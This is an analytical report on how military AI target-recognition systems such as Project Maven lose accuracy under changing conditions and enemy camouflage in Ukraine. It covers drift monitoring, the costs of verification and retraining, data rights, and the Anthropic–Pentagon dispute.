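The number of false detections also depends on the threshold. Floyd described a slider that let one operator see only objects scored at 80% or higher, while another lowered the threshold to 20% to catch things the eye might miss. *Point, click, destroy* does not say which setting produced the ten errors. Analysts evidently discarded many detections, because even on its busiest day the 18th Airborne Corps passed only 267 possible targets to Ukraine, according to Kraus.

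### How much of the loss better data can recover

Accuracy can drop in a new setting because the model is unfamiliar with the new images, which may also be harder for any model. Separating these causes requires a second model, trained in the new setting from the start. Suppose a model trained in the desert scores 70% there and 30% in the jungle, while a model trained on plenty of jungle images scores 60% in the jungle. Ten of the 40 percentage points lost are then due to the jungle being harder, because trees hide vehicles. The other 30 are due to unfamiliarity, and suitable training data could recover them.

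Nobody has published such a comparison for Maven, but retraining recovered part of the accuracy lost in Ukraine. The team gathered satellite images of the Russian armoured column on the road to Kyiv and had its suppliers retrain their models on them. Scores that had fallen to between 10% and 30% "started to come back up", Manson told The Wire China, without saying how far. *Point, click, destroy* reports that in 2021 and 2022 the team also narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. This suggests that few of the existing models transferred well, though the review does not explain why the team dropped the rest.

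Accuracy had only partly recovered two years after the invasion, when the figure of 30% in snow or cloud was reported, although Maven had already been through many rounds of improvement. Some of the remaining loss is probably due to the images themselves, since training a model can't recover what thick cloud hides from a camera. Radar works through cloud, and Maven uses it, but radar images need a model trained on radar, which has its own gaps in coverage.

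Targets in satellite images are so small that losing even a little detail can make them hard to identify. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, as director of NGA, said that an object his agency needs to identify from space fills about two hundredths of a percent of the picture (The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*). In an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, that is 200 pixels, or a square about 14 pixels wide. At that size, a strip of snow along one side of a truck can hide much of the detail needed to identify it.

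Work on recognising ships in the Pacific shows a similar limit. In 2023 the US military began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels. By 2025 officials could show the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that recognised a Chinese destroyer at least some of the time. Manson told The Wire China that, despite the enormous amount of data, accuracy was "not where anyone would want it to be". Some of the boats that do the tracking carry only one camera, and a drop of sea spray on the lens can interrupt tracking, so adding a second lens may help more than collecting another hundred thousand images.

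Developers in this programme also tried to move Maven's models from satellite imagery to drones, which changed both the sensor and the viewing angle. Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition had not succeeded on these drones. She attributed this partly to late deliveries, bureaucratic infighting and the difficulty of fitting the software to many types of aircraft, so the failure is weak evidence about the models themselves.

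Where real images are scarce, developers can generate synthetic ones. The case for this is strongest for weapons that an opponent hides, because the Air Force can't photograph a Russian missile from every angle the way a car company can get more pictures of pedestrians by sending out more cars. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, attributes brittleness to having too many training images from one vantage point and too few from others. Synthetic images could fill in the missing views. But developers make them from real data and assumptions about how the target looks, so if nobody has seen the missile from above, nobody can be sure that the synthetic overhead view is right. Simpson described no retest with synthetic data, so we can't tell from his experiment how much accuracy it would have recovered.

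### Following one system over time

Nearly all of these figures compare one place or sensor with another, but data drift develops while a fielded system stays in the same place. To measure drift, a study would keep one model frozen, check its output each month against a new, verified sample of its inputs, and report recall and false alarms separately for each kind of object.

The closest public account is in *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven Smart System. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather shifted. It still worked, but they consulted the developers, who improved it across different kinds of weather. Because the same users watched the same tool get worse, this is better evidence of drift than a move from Afghanistan to the Philippines. But it is an anecdote from anonymous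 interviews, with no measurement of how far performance fell.

A frozen model becomes less accurate when conditions change, however much or little it is used. One left unused from June to December would do just as badly in the December snow as one that ran every day. Manson has described algorithmic drift as a tendency to become less accurate "with usage over time", but usage does not cause the decline.

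More recent official statements about Maven concern speed. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that the best way to judge a year's progress with AI was by how quickly the agency ran its models, and that delays had fallen by 80%. In May 2025, according to Breaking Defense, he told a conference that one targeting cell had cut the time between sensing a target and engaging it from hours to minutes. Neither figure measures accuracy in snow, because a model can run faster without becoming more accurate. CSIS writes that Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since 2023 and 2024, but supports this with accounts of its features and use, not an accuracy score.

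NGA has also begun to accredit models for analysing imagery. According to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*, the agency has set criteria for accuracy and reliability and designed a standard model card, which describes a model and its performance. It had accredited two models by the time of that report, one of them within Maven. A card that gave results by region, season and sensor would be more useful to a commander in Ukraine than one that gave only an average.

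Computer vision may be mature for imagery taken in conditions that developers have covered well, but Manson's 2026 account of the Chinese ship models is hard to reconcile with a general claim of maturity. *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), from the Washington think tank SCSP, calls computer vision for imagery mature and criticises US intelligence and defence organisations for adopting it slowly. It cites tracking objects over time and detecting changes from a known baseline as proven uses. However, change detection needs a suitable baseline, and the first snowfall changes almost every part of a landscape.

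### Whether general-purpose models narrow the gap

Most of the figures above are for specialised models trained before 2024, so they are a poor guide to what the best current models could do. Developers train general-purpose vision models on a far wider range of images, including snow, jungle, fog and damaged vehicles, before anyone adapts them to military work. These models may also need fewer labelled examples to learn a new type of tank. Both advantages should reduce the accuracy lost to covariate shift.

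They will probably help less with radar images, with objects 14 pixels wide, or with equipment that rarely appears in public photographs. They also would not keep the share of false alerts from rising when most military vehicles leave an area.

Maven's use of the language model Claude does not test this idea. In the March 2026 interviews, Manson explained that Claude speeds up the work around a strike, such as planning and matching weapons to targets, while separate computer-vision models find objects in images. NGA has been testing multimodal models, which handle text and images together. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that at least three tests were under way and that the models would make identification faster and more complete, but he did not mention performance in unfamiliar conditions.

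A fair trial would test a general-purpose model and a specialised one on the same verified images from a familiar region and from one that neither had trained on, and would report both scores for each model. If the specialised model scored 70% in the familiar region and 30% in the new one, and the general-purpose model scored 90% and 50%, the general-purpose model would be much better in both regions, but each model's accuracy would still fall by 40 points. A commander who relied on either model's score from the familiar region would overestimate its accuracy in the new region by the same amount.

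## How opponents adapt to a learned targeting system

Unlike snow, an enemy army reacts to a targeting model. If a detector helps to destroy trucks, the enemy will change how they look or travel, and changes that seem to save trucks will spread. The detector's success thus makes its inputs drift away from its training distribution. Its developers can retrain it on the changed trucks, but that gives the enemy a reason to change them again.

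Russian supply trucks provide a partial example of this loop from 2026. That spring, Ukraine began using the Hornet, a US-made drone whose software can pick out possible targets for an operator to confirm or change. Tochnyi, an open-source monitoring group, located 55 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in April and 130 in May, according to the Kyiv Independent. In late May, pro-Russian bloggers began reporting trucks painted with zebra stripes.

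### Whether a disguise is worth its cost

Suppose an army has a 50% chance of losing a vehicle worth 100 units on a mission. A cover costing 10 units lowers the chance to 20%. The expected loss falls from 50 units to 20, so the cover saves 30 units, 20 more than it costs. If the chance of losing the vehicle were only 4%, even a perfect cover would save just 4 units on average and would not be worth fitting. A more successful detector therefore gives its opponent more reason to adapt.

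*Strategic Classification* (2015) treats decisions like this as a game. One player publishes a classifier, and the other then changes its own features, at a cost, to get a better result. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021), which uses the example of loan applicants, gives a formula for the second player's response:

new appearance = the *x*′ that maximises *h*(*x*′) − *c*(*x*, *x*′)

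Here *x* is the original appearance, *x*′ is a possible new one, *h*(*x*′) is the value of the treatment that *x*′ receives, and *c* is the cost of changing. For the vehicle, *h* is −50 without the cover and −20 with it. Subtracting the cover's cost of 10 gives −30, which is still better than −50, so the army fits the cover. Like snow, the cover doesn't change the correct label.

The developer wants a classifier that still works after opponents adapt. *Strategic Classification* proves that even approximating the best such classifier is NP-hard for general cost functions, which means no known method does it efficiently in every case. A nearly optimal classifier is possible for a more restricted class of cost functions. But an army doesn't publish what its camouflage costs, so the developer has to guess those costs.

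The opponent lacks information too. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), the second player never sees the classifier and has to estimate it from data. An army gets its data largely from its losses, so it can be slow to learn anything. Suppose painting a truck halves its chance of being destroyed on each trip, from 2% to 1%. The army would have to compare about 2,300 painted trips with 2,300 unpainted ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

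Cheap disguises are worth trying long before anyone has such evidence. If the paint costs 1 unit and has only a 10% chance of working this well, the expected savings cover its cost after ten trips. A painted truck shows that someone thought paint was worth trying, which is weak evidence that paint works.

### When retraining settles and when it cycles

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies repeated rounds of retraining and response. It writes the distribution of data as *D*(θ), a function of the model's parameters θ, because people respond to the model. Ordinary training minimises error on a fixed distribution, but the error on *D*(θ) is what matters in use. The paper calls a model performatively stable if, on the data its own use produces, no other model does better. Retraining on that data would return the same model, so the cycle of adaptation and retraining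 would end.

An example adapted from their paper shows when this cycle of retraining and reaction ends. Half the trucks on a road have canvas covers. At first, 90% of covered trucks and 10% of uncovered ones are military, and a model learns these figures. The army then takes the canvas off some of its trucks, and it uncovers more of them the more the model relies on canvas. If the model gives a covered truck a 50% + θ probability of being military, the true share of covered trucks that are military becomes 90% − *k*θ, where *k* measures how strongly the army reacts. The developer retrains the model on the new figures, and the army reacts again.

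| Version of the model | Probability given, *k* = 0.5 | True share, *k* = 0.5 | Probability given, *k* = 1 | True share, *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| Second | 70% | 80% | 50% | 90% |
| Third | 80% | 75% | 90% | 50% |
| Fourth | 75% | 77.5% | 50% | 90% |

With the weaker reaction, the two figures converge on about 77%, but the first model is still useless for a while. Its average squared error rises to 0.25, the same as if it gave every truck a probability of 50%. With the stronger reaction, the model alternates forever between relying on canvas and ignoring it, and is wrong every time.

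Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a stable model under certain conditions. The error measure must be smooth and strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and the data must not shift too much when the model changes slightly. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. Deep neural networks generally don't meet the convexity condition, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that retraining a drone's detector will converge. The framework also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data distribution both times, but an army that has already faced the model may react faster or differently the second time.

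Even when retraining converges, a model that is no longer optimal remains in use throughout the process, according to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026).

### Three forms of adaptation

Some changes that armies make to their vehicles for reasons unrelated to recognition can still confuse a model. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes the cages, nets, spikes and log armour that crews on both sides have added to protect their vehicles. Some tanks, nicknamed "turtle tanks", are covered by metal shells so large that they no longer have a tank's outline.

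An opponent can also change the camera's view without altering the target. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's drones now have Russian convoys riding out with four gun trucks* (2026) reports that Russian convoys have started travelling with gun trucks to shoot down drones. Ukrainian gun teams had similar success against Russian Shahed drones until the Shaheds began flying thousands of feet up. If Hornets climb to escape the guns, trucks will appear smaller and from a different angle in their cameras. It is unclear how high a Hornet can fly and still search effectively.

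Other adaptations can deceive a person watching a video feed as well as a model. In December 2026, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* described dummy weapons that Russian troops leave in plain view near better-hidden real ones. A month earlier, Miller's *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (2026) reported mannequins in trenches.

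The most specialised adaptations exploit the errors of a particular model. In *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, Kwik (2025) calls these evasion attacks. They can work because models sometimes fail on images that people find easy. Kwik cites an experiment in which researchers laid a grey texture over a picture of a tabby cat. Image classifiers labelled the altered image an elephant, while people still recognised a cat.

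Public reporting from Ukraine contains no clear case of an army designing inputs to fool a particular recognition model in use. The nearest equivalent involves radio-based drone detectors. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, citing Russian military bloggers, reports that Ukrainians obtained and analysed Russian detectors, then adapted their drones. The Hornet drone uses radio frequencies that the detectors miss.

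### Effects on recognition, radio links and people

The zebra stripes painted on Russian trucks are the clearest attempt in this war to defeat machine recognition. They make a truck easier for people to spot, so they are presumably meant to fool software by causing covariate shift. In Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026), the aerospace engineer Todd Humphreys explains that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", so that they no longer resemble the model's training images.

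Nobody has published detection rates for painted and unpainted trucks. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a reposted France 24 report, quotes a Russian blogger who thought the paint was unlikely to affect modern algorithms. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, adds that Ukrainian drones reportedly also carry thermal cameras, and paint does not hide an engine's heat.

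The paint may also fail if a person looks at the image. Newdick reasons that it only makes sense where Ukrainians are unlikely to see it, and that it is probably meant to avoid detection by a drone searching on its own. Developers could train a drone to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield resembles them.

The evidence is slightly better for the tyres that Russia began laying on parked bombers in 2023. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said a year later that "a lot of computer vision models" have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. Moore gave no error rates and did not say that the tyres had caused any weapon to miss a bomber.

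The effects of jamming are much better established, but they concern the radio link between drone and pilot. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, told France 24 that better jamming pushed developers towards drones that can operate without a link. It also pushed Ukraine back to an older technology, guidance by fibre-optic cable. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from the Institute for the Study of War, describes one Russian response, the Tyuvik, a drone that can strike on its own after an operator has chosen the target. Its developers presented it in June 2024 and announced serial production almost a year later, in May 2025.

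When jamming cuts a drone's link to its operator, drift in the recognition model becomes more dangerous, because the software has to finish the attack with no person watching who might notice that it has mistaken a school bus for a truck. A crash caused by jamming is not itself evidence of drift.

Deception has also worked on people. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) recalls making a fake radio call from a Ukrainian command post near Pokrovsk in January 2025. Two minutes later, Russian soldiers who had been listening in came out of a bunker to check a trench. Maurin, who has since founded a company that makes decoys, suggests that deception could mislead automated classifiers too, but calls this "my proposal, not an observed result".

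Maurin also describes the unarmed drones that Russia sends alongside armed ones. They reportedly make up half of its swarms, cost under $10,000 each, and carry a lens that gives them a radar signature close to that of an armed Shahed. Ukraine may then spend an interceptor worth several hundred thousand dollars or more on a foam drone. The main documented effect of these decoys is on air defence stocks, and they provide little evidence about how well a model recognises trucks in images.

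Russian forces have shifted from armour to small groups that take advantage of bad weather. A Ukrainian officer said that 30 to 40 Russian soldiers could slip into Pokrovsk in fog or rain, but no more than 10 in clear weather, according to Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Partial Battlefield Air Interdiction Enabled Recent Russian Advances in Pokrovsk*. The difference arises because fog makes drones harder to fly, so it is not evidence of how well a system recognises targets. Russian troops also rode into the city on motorcycles, and Euromaidan Press' *Just reaching the front line has become very risky* (2026) reports that Russian regiments rely on light vans to move men and supplies. On such a front, a detector trained mainly on tanks would rarely encounter a tank and would have to find its targets among vehicles that civilians also drive.

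Russia responded quickly to the Hornet. The painted trucks appeared in the same spring as the drone, and within days of the first photographs, swirling patterns had appeared as well as stripes. In early June 2026, a spokesperson for Brave1, Ukraine's state-backed defence technology platform, said that Ukrainian developers were adapting to each new camouflage, but did not say how quickly. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) reports Humphreys's estimate that retraining would take thousands of images of painted vehicles, and that any one design would have a "brief shelf life". Gathering those images is difficult because a detector keeps no record of the trucks it misses, so the images have to come from another source.

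### When military traffic looks civilian

Unlike stripes, which make a truck look different from everything else on the road, other Russian disguises imitate vehicles already there. In June 2026, Russian forces ordered fuel drivers not to wear uniform and delivered fuel in bread vans and ambulances, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia bans military uniforms on fuel drivers after Ukrainian strikes burn tankers* (2026). Khomenko, in *Russian Military Hides Supply Trucks as Civilian Vehicles to Evade Ukrainian Drones*, shows a military truck in occupied Crimea repainted as a civilian dump truck. Militarnyi's *Russians Use Civilian Cars to Deliver Fuel to Frontline Troops* (2026) describes a video about how a convoy of private cars from Dagestan carried a ton of petrol in jerry cans. These Ukrainian outlets have an interest in the story, but in the video Russians describe the practice themselves.

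Suppose 1,000 vehicles use a road, and 100 of them are military fuel trucks. A detector finds 90 of the trucks and wrongly flags 18 of the 900 civilian vans, so 83% of its alerts are correct. The army then moves its fuel into 100 vans that look exactly like the civilian ones. The detector still flags 2% of vans, so it now flags 2 that carry fuel and 18 that are civilian, and only 10% of its alerts are correct.

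Retraining can't fix this, because the images no longer contain the information needed to tell military vans from civilian ones. If developers made the detector flag half of all vans, it would find 50 of the military ones and flag 450 civilian ones, and the share of correct alerts would still be 10%. To do better, the attacker would need other evidence, such as a sighting of the van leaving a fuel depot. The alternative is to stop using appearance to choose which vans to attack on this road.

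When the army decides whether a disguise is worthwhile, it leaves out the danger to civilians. A bread van carrying army fuel may be a lawful target, but using it this way puts civilian bakers who drive the same kind of van at higher risk. That risk exists whether a person or a model identifies targets, although software that proposes targets faster than people can check them could multiply the errors.

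Updating a model to counter a disguise can also put civilians at risk. Marijan warned that a system trained too aggressively on the zebra pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building.

None of the reports about disguised fuel deliveries gives a count of any civilians whom Ukrainian drones struck by mistake as a result. Overall drone casualty figures would not provide one, partly because they include deliberate attacks on civilians. The Institute for the Study of War describes Russia's use of small piloted drones against civilians as intentional, so those deaths are not evidence of faulty recognition.

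An opponent could also try to turn a weapon against civilians. Boothby's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* considers a defensive system that interferes with a weapon's AI and causes the weapon to attack civilians. Kwik's *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* proposes using foreseeable harm to decide which side has the legal duties of an attacker. It is a separate question whether the interference also breaks the causal link to the weapon's developer.

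### One weakness is enough

In *Iterative Assessment*, Kwik describes an imbalance between attackers and defenders. The "attacker" is whoever tries to fool the model, even if that is a truck crew hiding from a drone, and the "defender" is the military that uses the model. The attacker needs to find only one weakness, while the defender can protect only against weaknesses it already knows about. Kwik concludes that a military was not necessarily negligent if it didn't know about a weakness that an enemy exploited.

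The more disguises opponents try, the more likely they are to find one that works. If each disguise has an independent 1% chance of fooling a detector and 100 units each try a different one, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. Fixing weaknesses one by one may also create others. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that repeatedly tuning a model for one setting can make it perform worse in other settings that its original training covered.

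The attacker's advantage is smaller in practice than in this calculation. One success among 100 disguises helps little if nobody can tell whether a truck survived because of its paint or because no drone flew over. A disguise that fools the camera may not fool a thermal sensor or an operator. It also becomes less effective with use because, as Maurin points out, a system trained on confirmed examples of a fake will label it as fake.

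Kwik's conclusion is more convincing for a weakness that nobody had reason to look for, such as a texture that makes a classifier label a cat as an elephant, than for a type of tactic that is already publicly known. By May 2025, lawyers and engineers at a US military law symposium were discussing a scenario in which an enemy put tyres on tanks to defeat automatic recognition, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. A developer who delivered a vehicle detector a year later could not have known which pattern Russian crews would paint on their trucks, but had good reason to test the detector on vehicles with altered surfaces.

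## Detecting drift and retraining the model in the field

When snow or a new disguise makes a detector less accurate in the field, someone has to notice and then change the model. Software called a monitor can help by running beside the model and raising an alarm when the model's inputs or results differ from what its developers expected. Hodge and colleagues pair the monitor with an update strategy, a plan for what people should do immediately after an alarm and how they should find and fix its cause.

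### How a monitor works

One kind of monitor compares a batch of recent images with a reference sample from the training data. It can do this using embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a network converts images before it chooses labels. Embeddings are a better basis for comparison than raw pixels, because two photographs of the same truck differ in nearly every pixel. Fiddler AI, a supplier to a US Navy project on underwater target recognition, sells a drift monitor that works on image embeddings.

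A standard test for comparing the two samples is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a similarity score, *k*, which is near 1 for two almost identical embeddings and near 0 for very different ones:

MMD² = average *k* within the reference sample + average *k* within the recent sample − 2 × average *k* between the samples

Suppose the averages are 0.62, 0.58 and 0.50. MMD² is then 0.62 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.20, whereas two samples from the same distribution would give a figure close to 0. To check whether 0.20 could arise by chance, the monitor shuffles all the images together, splits them into two new groups and recalculates MMD², perhaps 1,000 times. It raises an alarm if the original figure is higher than at least 950 of the shuffled ones.

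This test needs no labels, so it can run every day, and it can detect snow, dust or a new camera. It misses captured tanks, because their images haven't changed. It also responds only weakly to prior shift. When the brigade in the earlier example withdraws and military vehicles fall from 20% of traffic to 2%, the share of correct alerts falls from 82% to 27%, but MMD² is only about 3% (0.18²) of what it would be between a purely military sample and a purely civilian one.

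Counting alerts works better in that case, since they fall from 220 to 67 per 1,000 vehicles. If recall *r* and the false-alarm rate *f* haven't changed, the alert rate *a* even gives the new share of military vehicles:

*s* = (*a* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*) = (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 2%

It would also give 2% if snow had cut the alerts to the same number, although the true share would still be 20%.

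Comparing batches also produces alarms about harmless changes, such as a new image-compression setting, because the test measures differences in the data rather than the model's accuracy. Even if nothing changes, a weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 74% chance of raising at least one false alarm in six months.

Another kind of monitor scores how unfamiliar each image is, for instance by measuring the distance from its embedding to the nearest training examples. Unlike a comparison of batches, this can give a warning before a particular strike. The developer might set the threshold so that the monitor flags 5% of familiar images. If 10 of the 1,000 vehicles seen in a day are unfamiliar and the monitor catches 8 of them, it will also flag about 50 familiar ones, so only about 14% of its warnings will be correct.

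Scoring single images misses both prior shift and captured tanks, because each vehicle still looks familiar. It can also miss some covariate shift. A network mainly keeps the features that helped it during training, so the civilian truck with the sun-baked roof in the earlier example may get an embedding close to those of military vehicles.

The remaining method is to check the model's answers against ground truth.

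| Monitor | Snow covers the trucks (covariate shift) | The brigade leaves (prior shift) | Tanks change sides (concept drift) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares batches of images | Usually detects it | Detects it faintly, and can't tell it from covariate shift | Misses it |
| Scores single images | Detects it if the embedding registers the snow | Misses it | Misses it |
| Checks answers against ground truth | Detects it | Detects it in the share of correct alerts; overall accuracy can hide it | Detects it if the check establishes whose tank it is |

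### The cost of ground truth

Suppose a detector identified 90% of vehicles correctly at delivery, and its users want to know if that has fallen to 80%. They verify its answers for *n* randomly chosen vehicles and raise an alarm if too few are correct. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting the drop if it has happened.

Accuracy in a sample varies around the true accuracy *p* with a standard deviation of √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]. That is 0.3/√*n* when *p* is 90% and 0.4/√*n* when it is 80%. To keep false alarms to 5%, the alarm line must lie 1.645 standard deviations below 90%. To catch 80% of real falls, it must lie 0.842 standard deviations above 80%. These two distances have to fill the gap of 10 percentage points:

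0.10 = (1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4) / √*n*

So √*n* is about 8.3, and *n* is about 69. The alarm line is at about 84%. This calculation uses the normal approximation, and an exact binomial calculation gives about 78 cases. With only 20 cases, the users would catch the fall about 37% of the time.

The number needed depends heavily on the size of the fall. Detecting a drop from 90% to 85% takes about 253 cases, but five verified alerts are enough to detect the fall from 82% to 27% when the brigade leaves. An alarm triggered when two or fewer of the five alerts are correct would detect that fall about 87% of the time, with a false-alarm rate below 5%.

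Recall takes much more work to check, because only real military vehicles count towards it. Finding 69 of them requires verifying about 345 vehicles if they are 20% of traffic, and about 3,450 if they are 2%.

The people who check the model's labels also make mistakes. Bloomberg reported that soldiers identified tanks correctly 84% of the time. If a checker choosing between two labels is right that often and errs independently of the model, a model that is 90% accurate will appear 77% accurate, and one that is 80% accurate will appear 70% accurate. The gap shrinks from 10 points to about 7, and the number of cases needed to detect the drop rises from 69 to about 250.

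In war, verified cases often arrive late. A force may have to wait until it captures the ground or another aircraft can return, and by then a burned-out truck may be hard to identify. The cases are also unrepresentative, because a force has more reason to look at what it struck than at what it ignored. Suppose the detector raises 67 alerts after the brigade leaves, 18 of them correct. An operator rejects 40 of the 49 wrong alerts and approves the other 9 along with the 18 correct ones, so the force strikes 27 vehicles. A team that inspects only the wrecks would find that 18 of the 27 alerts (67%) were correct, when the detector's true figure is 18 of 67 (27%). If investigators instead look mainly at strikes that led to complaints, the detector will seem worse than it is.

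Neither team would learn anything about the military vehicles that the detector missed. To find those, someone has to check a random sample of the vehicles that raised no alert. A small sample can be enough. If the brigade has gone, 2 of the 933 unflagged vehicles are military, but if it is hidden under snow, 173 are. A random check of 20 unflagged vehicles would find at least one military vehicle about 98% of the time in the snow and about 4% of the time if the brigade has left. It is hard to persuade a busy unit to send a drone to look at 20 vehicles that its software has classified as harmless.

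### From an alarm to a new version

Some responses to an alarm need no new model. A commander can stop using the detector in snow or require a second source for every alert, and an operator can raise the threshold. These steps limit the damage while someone looks for the cause.

Drift may have a cause that does not call for retraining. Hodge and colleagues list, as one source of covariate shift, a software module that calculates temperature in Celsius when the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit. An engineer should repair the module. If developers instead retrained the model on the faulty readings, the model would go wrong again once somebody fixed the module.

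In *Improving Automated Retraining of Machine-Learning Models*, Brower-Sinning describes how data scientists retrain models by hand. They compare the original data with data from operations, examine where the model failed and what consequences the failures had, and select data for retraining. They then prepare the inputs, build a new model and test it. They spend much of their time on the analysis and selection. Automated pipelines can save that time by refitting the old model to new data, but Brower-Sinning warns that this produces a greater range of errors because the refitting doesn't account for why the model performed badly.

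Retraining a field detector starts with collecting images of the new conditions, including vehicles that the detector missed. People label these images, and developers decide how to mix them with the old ones. If the new condition is snow, a few snow images among many others would have little effect on training, but a model trained only on snow images may get worse in summer. The developers then train a new version and test it on verified images from both seasons that were not used in training. Finally, the military approves the new version, which may involve a new legal review, and technicians install it on every device.

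The best-documented figures for how long this cycle takes come from Project AMMO, a US Navy programme for underwater drones that look for mines. Alex Campbell, the Navy lead at the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, explained the need for it by pointing out that the seabed in the Red Sea looks different from the seabed off Hawaii. Latent AI, one of the project's suppliers, reports his remark and says that retraining and updating could take up to six months.

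In an exercise in the fall of 2023, the Navy cut the time for a model update by 97%, from six months to a few days, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*. Verdict gives the same times, citing a DIU blog post. *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs*, by the main supplier, Domino Data Lab, reports that retraining fell from 12 months to 6 days and deployment to the underwater vehicles fell from 6 months to 6 days. The 97% matches the deployment figure. If the two stages happen one after the other, a whole update now takes 12 days rather than 18 months.

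These figures come from the buyer and its suppliers, and they measure speed, not whether the new models found more mines. The Navy has kept buying. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported one award, and Tom's Hardware's *US Navy signs deal with AI firm for training underwater drones* reported a $99.7 million award in 2026 for software intended for use against Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz.

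Faster updates matter most where conditions change often. If the enemy changes tactics every 90 days and an update takes 180, the model is always out of date. If an update takes 6 days, the model is out of date about 7% of the time, assuming someone notices each change immediately. But if detecting a change requires 69 verified cases, a force that can verify three a day needs 23 days. Detection then takes about four times as long as the update, so faster retraining would save little time.

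Mine-hunting is also easier to check than strikes on vehicles. A mine on the seabed usually stays where it is, so a diver or another drone can go back to it, whereas a fuel truck can drive away before anyone confirms what it was. The Navy's six days is therefore probably optimistic for a detector used on roads.

### Frozen models and models that learn in use

A model that learns in use could avoid much of this delay by adjusting its parameters after every few cases, but it is hard to decide how many recent cases it should learn from. With three verified cases a day, the last 20 cover about a week and give an accuracy estimate with a standard error of about 7 percentage points when the true figure is 90%, so the model would often adjust to random variation. Using the last 200 cases reduces that error to about 2 points, but those cases span more than two months, and some may predate the change.

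Retraining on unverified cases is quicker but more dangerous. As the earlier example of accepted alerts showed, it can reinforce a detector's mistakes. An opponent could also try to introduce new ones, for instance by parking decoys where the detector will find them and an operator will confirm them.

Continual learning also makes testing harder. A test result applies to one set of parameters, so it no longer applies once the model has updated them. If 100 drones learn separately, a force may soon have 100 different models, each with its own errors. Drones running the same frozen model all make the same error in the same conditions, which is worse when it happens but makes the error easier to find and fix.

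The Navy's compromise is to keep the drones' models fixed between updates, while people quickly retrain, test and install new versions. A person can then stop a model trained on bad data from reaching a weapon, and the Navy can restore the old version if the new one is worse. For targeting, this seems better than letting a model change itself in use, unless conditions change faster than people can install updates.

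### Who holds the data, the weights and the rights

Detecting drift and retraining the model requires data from the field, the model's weights (its learned parameters), the legal right to change them, and access to the networks where the model runs. Different organisations often hold these.

Field data usually stay with the military, and some never reach anyone. The Molniya drones in the Zaporizhzhia case had no antennas, so they could not send back images of what they attacked, and an explosion may destroy any record on board. If the images are lost, nobody can use them in a batch comparison to check for drift.

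The right to change a model depends on the contract. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that the Pentagon usually obtains rights to the technical data it needs to operate, maintain and install equipment and to train its users. Those rights don't usually cover upgrades, which the Pentagon used to buy from the original manufacturer. This led to "vendor lock", where the military could not seek competing bids for later work. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office found that a lack of data rights had limited plans for maintaining aircraft such as the C-17 and F-22. In August 2025 the Pentagon published a guide to obtaining rights in AI systems.

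Rights to a model are of limited use without the people who built it. Google worked on Project Maven but chose not to seek further contracts after employees protested, so others had to take over. Google probably could not have stopped partway through its contract, since Trope notes that defence contracts under the standard procurement rules require a contractor to keep working while a dispute is pending. This requirement protects the military only until the contract ends.

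A new developer can't start immediately, either. Vetting for Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That is about 90 times as long as the Navy's 6-day retraining cycle.

Work in the Navy project is deliberately divided. ExecutiveBiz lists five companies that supply tools for tracking, changing and redeploying models, and the Navy's machine-learning developers use those tools. If the Navy also holds the model weights and the necessary rights, it can replace one company and still update its models.

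### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute over who controls a model after delivery reached the US courts in 2026. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's language model for national security users, since March 2025. In the fall of 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company's proposals came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws.

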